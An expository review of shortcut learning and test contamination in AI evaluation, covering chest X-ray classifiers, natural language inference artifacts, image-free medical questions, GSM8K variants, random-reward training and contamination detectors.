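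Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Images from a single hospital can also contain such cues. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

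### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt such a system from similar data. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection gathered from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any difference between the two collections therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and explains that it allows a system to learn to recognise datasets instead of disease (University of Washington, Allen School, 2021).

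DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, hoping it would contain fewer such differences. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the training source but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other source. The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Those trained on the Spanish data generalised no better than the others.

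A model could do poorly elsewhere even if it had not learned a shortcut. Many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test, but their lungs may have looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The performance gap remained, and simpler networks did no better.

To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They then tested the letters by exchanging them between a positive and a negative image. This raised the network's odds of COVID-19 in the negative image from about one in a million to about even. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size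 had as large an effect. This was a single pair of images, but a network that diagnosed disease from the lungs should hardly have reacted.

Testing at a new hospital reveals only the cues that change between hospitals. Networks can detect a patient's sex in X-rays from any hospital, and if more men than women in the data have COVID-19, using sex as a cue will raise the score at any hospital. Zech and colleagues give a worse example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

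Nobody has a complete list of such cues. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that image contrast and sharpness can serve as shortcuts in COVID-19 data. But blocking a known cue can help. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It did better at outside hospitals than one trained in the standard way.

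### Judging a conclusion without its premise

These classifiers learned one narrow task, so a defender of general methods could argue that broader training would have prevented the problem. Research on language tests that argument better. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The two best-known datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, contain hundreds of thousands of pairs. Paid workers received the first sentence of each pair and wrote a second one for each of the three answers.

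Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. Without the first sentences, the task should be impossible, and always choosing the most common answer is right about a third of the time. The classifier was right for about 67% of the SNLI pairs and 53% of the MultiNLI pairs. The workers' writing habits made this possible. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to write that nobody is doing what it describes, so words such as "nobody" and "no" pointed to a contradiction. Vague words such as "outdoors" suggested that the second sentence followed from the first, and added details suggested that it neither followed from the first nor contradicted it.

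The researchers then retested leading models on only the SNLI pairs that the simple classifier had got wrong. Accuracy fell from about 85% to 70%, so the models had benefited from the workers' habits. But 70% is still far better than guessing, so they must also have been using the first sentence.

Using both sentences does not guarantee that a model has compared their meanings. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models simply checked whether the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. They built a test called HANS, in which this rule is right for half of the pairs and wrong for the other half. One pair is:

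- The doctor was paid by the actor.
- The doctor paid the actor.

The second sentence does not follow from the first, where the actor pays. The overlap rule wrongly implies that it does, because every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

The researchers tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including the pre-trained model BERT, which scored about 84% on MultiNLI. All four did very well on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and a model that merely could not interpret passive sentences would have scored near that, so such low scores are strong evidence that the models were following the rule.

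The models relied on this rule because it usually worked in their training data. MultiNLI contains 2,419 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 of them and does not in the other 261, so the rule is right in about eight of every nine such cases. When the researchers added pairs like those in HANS to the training data, the models improved greatly, which shows that they could learn the difference but had seen few counterexamples in the original data.

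### What broader pre-training changed

Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar failure on a dataset of arguments, where BERT relied on cues such as the word "not" and fell to chance when researchers removed them. BERT had already trained on books and Wikipedia before it learned this task, so some pre-training was not enough to prevent the failure.

More pre-training did help. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Lifu Tu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model trained on about ten times as much text. Accuracy on the whole of HANS rose from roughly 60% for the smaller version of BERT to a little under 80% for the larger version of RoBERTa. They attribute this to better pre-trained models learning more from the few training examples that contradict the cue. When they removed most of those examples, the pre-trained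 models did as badly as models with no pre-training. So a pre-trained model needed fewer counterexamples, but it still needed some.

The improvement also varied widely between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random choices made in training. The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Pre-training therefore did not prevent the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

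Larger models relied on a different cue. Nick McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM on pairs in which they had replaced the first sentence with an unrelated one. The models were more likely to label the second sentence as following from the first if it stated something presented as fact in their training data. This cue came from pre-training, unlike "nobody", which the paid workers had put into the test by accident.

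HANS has been online since 2019, and its many sentences are built from a few templates, so a current model's near-perfect score could be due to HANS examples in its training data.

### Medical questions without the image

Developers often test current general models on medical questions that come with a scan or photograph. Researchers can remove the image, just as Gururangan and colleagues removed the first sentence. The resulting score shows how well the model can answer from the text alone, but not whether it ignores the image when it has one.

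In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 with and without the images on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Without the images, its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. Each question also describes the case briefly, so GPT-5 could have reasonably inferred some answers from the symptoms. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing.

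The remaining clue was in the answer options. Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy dropped to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, since the wrong options were now easy to rule out. The original options may have helped GPT-5 answer without the image because it had memorised some of the published questions, or because the right option tends to stand out among the wrong ones the question's author chose.

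In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without any images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. In every case, the model scored more than half as many points without images as with them.

Those figures make the problem look larger than it is, because they include lucky guesses. On one benchmark, which consists of yes-or-no questions, guessing gets half the answers right, so the images can add at most 50 percentage points. The table below subtracts the 20% expected from guessing on five-option tests, using counts from Asadi and colleagues and the 175 NEJM questions from Gu and colleagues.

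| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Share of the score above guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, 175 questions | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 38% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 57% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 25% |

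On this measure, the models keep between a quarter and a little over half of their score when the images are removed. Gemini 3 Pro has the higher score with images and the lower score without them. This would be expected if it made more use of images, but it may also have declined to answer more often when the image was missing.

Some of the cues are too subtle for people to spot. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions came from the same source as the training questions, so this is the same weakness that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. The result shows that the wording alone can produce a top score,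 but not that the leading models got their scores this way.

To find questions that a model can answer from the text alone, benchmark makers often tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when it got the same questions with no mention of the missing image. Without the instruction, models often described an image they had never received. So the usual check probably misses some of these questions.

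Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions. The procedure kept only questions that the models had got wrong without the image, so this score is not a fair measure of GPT-5.1's visual ability. But it is below the 20% expected from guessing, so something was leading the model to wrong answers, most likely the same wording that had misled it without the image.

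Swapping the image tests more directly whether a model uses it. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign of brittleness. But GPT-5 still switched to the new correct answer about half the time, which it could not have done from the text alone.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One model answered yes whatever the image showed. Another changed its answers with the image, but not in line with the correct diagnosis. Four systems did use the image, but they left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the researchers substituted an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right. Where the image was necessary, the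 best system beat a text-only medical model by 10.4% in balanced accuracy, which gives the yes and no cases equal weight.

When text and image conflict, vision language models tend to follow the text. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that misleading text pushed every model below chance, to between 17% and 34%, while replacing the image usually made little difference. Given only the image, GPT-5 scored 67% and Gemini 3 Pro 68%, where chance is 50%. Both models could therefore read the images to some extent, but they gave them little weight when the text suggested a different answer.

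How well a model can answer without the image depends heavily on how people write the questions. On two older radiology benchmarks, models answered 11.5–33% of questions correctly from the text alone. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which was designed to avoid clues in the text, they answered only 2–10% of the open-ended questions correctly this way. *SurgCheck* (2026) found that text-only accuracy varied widely even within one set of questions about surgical images. A model trained on these questions identified the surgeon's action 79.4% of the time with the image and 72.6% without it. Many questions named the instrument, which largely gives away the action, and accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers wrote "tool" instead.

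## School mathematics tested with new and altered questions

Models usually have to answer school mathematics problems with a number rather than choose from a list, so the wording of answer options can't give the answer away. The main concern about a high score is that the model may have seen the problems before. Researchers have mostly checked for this by writing new problems or changing old ones.

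The best-known collection is GSM8K. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released its roughly 8,500 problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* because the language models of the time struggled with multi-step mathematics. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. He writes 6 pages each time, which makes 12 a week and 624 a year. The test uses 1,319 of the problems, which anyone can download with their solutions.

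### A newly written twin

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a second version of GSM8K that the data company Scale AI paid people to write. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one of that length, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the company discarded the problem if their answers differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this step and a final quality check. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

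A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder than GSM8K's. The researchers therefore showed people four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test is probably no harder. The researchers also compared the scores of GPT-2, a model older than GSM8K, but this check was less useful because GPT-2 solved less than 1% of the problems in either test.

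Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model, had the largest drop, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4%, and nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did at least slightly worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time had little or no drop. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on the new test.

Phi-2 solved half the problems in GSM1k, but would have scored close to zero if it had only memorised GSM8K. Most of its GSM8K score therefore came from something that also worked on new problems of the same kind, although that score overstated how well it could solve such problems by about six points.

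The leading models' scores may have held steady because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them before. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

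The size of the drops also depended on how the models were prompted and scored. When the researchers used a different set of worked examples in the prompt, the drop for the chat version of Llama 3 8B shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and Phi-2's from 6.3 to 3.4. A mathematics model from DeepSeek went from 18.7% on GSM8K to 76.0%, probably because the scoring software had been rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. The original low score was a benchmark artefact that had hidden a drop. With the first prompt, the model did better on the new test than on GSM8K, but with the second it did 6.4 points worse.

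To find out whether memory was responsible, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. The models that found the test more probable also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would be a much stronger link. If 0.36 is the correlation itself, as the detailed analysis has it, one ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.)

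The exceptions suggest other causes. The score of Math-Shepherd, a model whose developers had rewarded individual steps of its solutions, dropped by 7.2 points although the model did not assign an especially high probability to the GSM8K text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training gave the model correct solution steps without the questions. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet the models' scores hardly dropped. Developers can also inflate a score without any test questions in the training data, by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

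Because its writers deliberately imitated GSM8K, GSM1k could detect memory of the problems but not practice on near-copies.

### The same problems with other numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, altered existing problems, which takes less work than writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. In one original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The tube must contain 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. An altered version could have 48 blocks, 27 animals, 36 rings and a total of 231, which makes 120 balls. Someone who can solve the first should be able to solve the second in the same way.

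Of the 25 models, 21 scored better on the original problems than they typically did on the altered sets. Changing only the names made little difference to the average, and changing the numbers made more. Several of these models were also tested on GSM1k, so the two tests can be compared. The GSM8K scores in the table differ between the two comparisons because the prompts were different and the GSM-Symbolic comparison used only 100 of the original problems.

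| Model | GSM8K and GSM1k | GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6% → 50.4% | 53.0% → 41.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 35.3% → 32.9% | 42.0% → 30.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% → 69.0% | 74.0% → 74.6% |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% → 82.5% | 89.0% → 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% → 92.9% | 95.0% → 94.9% |

The Phi models showed signs of memorisation on both tests, and GPT-4o showed none on either. The results differ for Llama 3, which did worse on newly written problems but not on altered ones. If it had memorised the GSM8K problems, changing their numbers should have lowered its score too.

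Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested more broadly that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. Critics soon questioned whether the drops in accuracy were larger than chance alone would produce.

Suppose a model would solve 88% of such problems in the long run. Its score on a set of 100 would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2 points, so any score from 82% to 94% would be unsurprising. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the original problems and an average of 82.1% on the altered versions. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov applied this reasoning to all 25 models. Only three did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did significantly better. When they analysed several models together, they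 found weak evidence of a general decline.

Even these counts are uncertain. The results table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists the same average and standard deviation on the altered problems for the basic and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The two versions of Gemma 7B also share a result. These look like copying errors, and they affect two of the four models that Ivanova and colleagues singled out, including the one that supposedly improved.

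Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided this problem by running 20 of the open models again. They also improved the statistical method by letting each problem template have its own difficulty. Ivanova and colleagues had treated the original and altered problems as unrelated sets, which makes a real drop harder to detect because the sets share templates, and a hard template is hard in both. Długosz and colleagues found a significant drop in eight of the 20 models, where chance alone would produce about one.

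The drop was partly due to the new numbers. In the template for the toy problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so the original values of 62 and 14 cannot occur. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the altered problems contain larger numbers overall. After they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote its solutions as short programs and a computer did the arithmetic, so it had apparently been setting up the problems correctly and then miscalculating.

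Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered whether arithmetic errors explained the drop and thought them unlikely to matter much. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. At these rates, the model would get all the arithmetic right in a four-calculation problem 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a difference of about two points. Gemma's score fell by eight points, so arithmetic errors could explain perhaps a quarter of the drop. Długosz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, they found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

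In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so any variation is a bad sign. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed version of a problem it had solved. Ivanova and colleagues reply that people also forget to carry a digit or copy a number wrongly. Neither group tested people on the altered problems, so their work doesn't show whether the models made mistakes more often than a competent pupil would.

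Longer problems showed larger differences between the models. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In a harder version, the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. An hour then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount. With two such additions, the score of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 94.9% to 88.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early release of the reasoning model o1, scored 92.7% on the ordinary versions and 94.0% on the longer ones.

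Accuracy should fall somewhat as problems get longer, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a more revealing test by training Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added condition. The model got slightly better at other problems with one added condition but worse at problems with two. The training had not taught it a procedure that extended to slightly longer problems.

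### Five smaller kiwis

The most widely cited result in *GSM-Symbolic* comes from adding an irrelevant clause to a question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

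Every model did much worse on problems with the extra clause. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues found the drops statistically significant for all 25 models. Showing Llama 3 8B or Phi-3 eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into arithmetic operations without understanding what the statements mean.

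But some of the clauses may have been relevant. One published example is a question about how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues count the donation as irrelevant. A reader could reasonably think the question was about the items that remain, since mentioning the donation would otherwise be odd.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 altered GSM8K problems. The models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study. Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One of these mentioned a discount for buying at least 50 items, but the customer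 was buying fewer. A rejected clause gave a second price from the previous month. On the 117 problems that passed, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had also tested GPT-4o, so the result casts doubt on their original interpretation as well as showing how newer models perform. It is not conclusive, because a language model screened the clauses for ambiguity and may have rejected those that confuse language models, whether or not they would confuse a person. Opus 4.6 also screened the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The drop vanished under either selection, but the two models clearly differed in which clauses they classed as irrelevant. Asking people to solve the rejected problems would show whether the problems or the models were at fault, though in the kiwi problem it is hard to see how 185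 could be right.

### Random rewards that seemed to work

Results on altered problems can only suggest that a model has memorised the originals. There is more direct evidence for Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. As already mentioned, these models could complete test questions from their opening parts. Researchers found this while trying to explain a strange result.

Developers often improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In 2025, several groups reported that Qwen2.5 models also improved when the rewards did not favour correct answers. Rewarding answers at random raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and so did rewarding certain wrong answers. The same rewards had little effect on Llama models or made them worse.

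*Reasoning or Memorization?*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, traces this to contamination. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers *n* greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, up to the first "is". The model completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same opening, generated a different question.

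Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a set released after the model. It completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition and none from 2025, although each year has only 30 problems. If the model were guessing the ends of formulaic questions, it should have done about equally well for both years.

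To see whether meaningless rewards would help on problems that no model could have memorised, the researchers wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions. The answers often have many decimal places, so they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* the correct one, and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 40 and the model gives 40.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and about 0.006 for the relative error, so the reward is about 0.74.

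*Reasoning or Memorization?* describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts it had made at each problem before training. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards soon ruined its performance.

Random rewards improved scores on MATH-500 partly because of format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when the harness wrapped the questions in a chat template that the model had not trained on, and any training helped it adjust. The researchers explain the rest of the gain by a feature of the training algorithm, which stops strengthening a word in an update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. A word with probability 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6. For a word with probability 0.85, the limit would be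 1.02, so it never applies. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write, which is usually the correct answer if it has memorised the problem.

This account is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate contamination. MATH-500 and the arithmetic expressions also differ in the mathematics they require and in how the researchers scored the answers. Shao and colleagues, who had reported the effect of random rewards, proposed that such rewards encourage useful habits the model already has, such as writing out a solution as computer code. Such a habit might help with competition problems but not with long sums. *Reasoning or Memorization?* counters that the model's answers changed much less during training on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic, as one would expect if it was recalling stored solutions. Repeating the experiment with new competition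 problems would make the comparison fairer.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had memorised much of MATH-500, was also better than Llama 3.1 8B at new arithmetic problems. When both were trained with correct rewards, only Qwen surpassed the best of its own 16 earlier attempts.

### School and competition mathematics in late 2026

In a generated test, such as random arithmetic, a program produces new problems for every run. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) does this for 44 tasks, from basic arithmetic to puzzles for which the number of possible solutions grows exponentially. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, too many for a model to memorise the answers, and a program can check every solution. Of the 101 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2% on the hardest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27.2%.

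These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.8% lower, and that of its smallest version, GPT-5 nano, was 44.0% lower. A model may use a correct method but make errors when carrying out many steps without tools, as a person would in a long enough puzzle. Generating new problems also does not prevent models from being trained on the task, because developers can use the same kind of generator to produce training data.

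School mathematics no longer distinguishes the leading models. GPT-4o had already reached about 95% on both the original and the altered problems in 2024, which leaves little room for later models to improve. GSM1k has also lost its main advantage, because newer models may have trained on it. Scale AI promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest.

Competitions are a better check because they set new problems every year. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models could not have done this by recalling the answers, although both had certainly trained on large amounts of competition mathematics. By late 2026, unsolved research problems were the more demanding test.

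Scores were most clearly inflated for small open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Phi-2 and Yi-6B-Chat, which lost several points on new problems, and for the Qwen2.5 models, which could recite much of a public test. Even these models solved many problems they could not have seen. GPT-4o held its score on both new and altered problems, so it evidently did not depend on memory of GSM8K, and the remaining evidence against it comes from clauses that may have been ambiguous. None of these tests measured how much a model gained from practising on near-copies. Measuring that requires control over the training data, which researchers have had when, for example, they deliberately trained models on copies of the MATH test.

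## Models whose training data are known

Outsiders can neither control nor read the training data of most leading models. They can only infer contamination from a model's behaviour, as researchers did when Qwen2.5 completed competition questions word for word. Few cases are that clear, and two methods of detecting contamination can give very different results for the same questions.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, for contamination. They searched the web for each question and flagged it if the results contained the correct answer and a good part of the wording. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. They also hid either a word of the question or one of its wrong options, and asked six models to restore the missing text. This flagged 72.5%. Neither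 figure is a good estimate of contamination, because a question found online may not be in the training data, and a model can restore some missing words, such as the last word of "At high altitude, water boils at a lower temperature", without having seen the question.

### Detectors and cut-off dates

More careful detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. Dataset inference compares questions that the model may have trained on with similar questions that it certainly never trained on. CoDeC puts another item from the same benchmark before each question. The extra item usually helps a model predict unfamiliar material, so if it lowers the model's confidence on most questions, the model has probably seen the benchmark or something very like it. A third method works like dataset inference but uses a language model to write the comparison text.

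In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested all three methods on 25 models. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). In one part of the study, half of the text collections came from the models' training data. Dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases and the third method in 12. CoDeC was right in 16, exactly half, because it flagged every collection as training data.

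Dataset inference did well because the researchers could compare the suspect text with unseen text of exactly the same kind. When the two differed for a reason unrelated to training, the method could mistake that difference for contamination. Published benchmarks rarely have a matching unseen set, and Scale AI had to pay people to write one for GSM8K.

Contamination is even harder to detect in models that reason before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning hides the traces of test questions that appeared earlier in a model's training. A negative result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting such a result only with the method used and the access the testers had.

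Researchers can avoid the problem by using questions written after the model's training ended, if they know when that was. A developer's stated cut-off date usually refers to pre-training, and later stages can include newer material, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data run to September 2025 and its later training data to May 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. The review found no stated cut-off for DeepSeek, Qwen and two other Chinese developers. Anthropic's current models have a cut-off of June 2026, which leaves only a few months' worth of new questions.

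### Copies of the MATH test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) contaminated their own models on purpose, so they did not have to guess at the contamination. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which consists of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights.

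Including up to 10 copies of the test problems in the training data made almost no difference to the share the models solved. At around 100 copies, scores jumped, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models solved practically none of them, as would be expected from pure memorisation. But models trained on no copies couldn't solve the problems either, so the experiment cannot show how memory and mathematical ability combine in a model that has both.

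A hundred copies of the test also make up a very large share of the training data for models of this size. They account for about 2% of the largest model's roughly 7 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and about a fifth of the smallest model's. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so 100 copies would be a tiny share of their data. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, which suggests that the share matters as well as the number. But larger models memorise more easily, so these results don't show how many copies it would take to inflate a leading model's score.

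The memorised solutions were also fragile when models chose tokens more randomly. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on few copies. Recitation suffers because each token is another chance to slip. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 99%, it recites a solution of 100 tokens without a slip 37% of the time, but a solution of 400 tokens only 2% of the time. A model that can work out the answer has many acceptable ways to write the solution, so one unexpected word need not ruin it.

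Schaeffer and colleagues then trained the models on MATH's separate set of practice problems. This made the heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, but on problems with changed numbers, the same training improved the predictions in 14 of 17 cases. The models were forgetting the test while learning some mathematics, so a model can do worse on a contaminated test even as its ability grows.

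The paper's most dramatic claim is that a single copy of the test in the training data lets a model predict the test better than unlimited training on clean data would. Here, prediction means the probability the model assigns to the published solutions. A single copy hardly changed the share of problems solved. The claim also depends on extrapolating to infinity from a curve fitted to very small models.

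### Equivalents in the training data of Olmo 3

Developers usually delete training texts that share long runs of words with a test question, which removes exact copies but not soft contamination. For example, if a test asks for a program that finds the second-smallest number in a list, this filter would leave in a training problem that asks for the runner-up in a list of race times, although the same program solves both.

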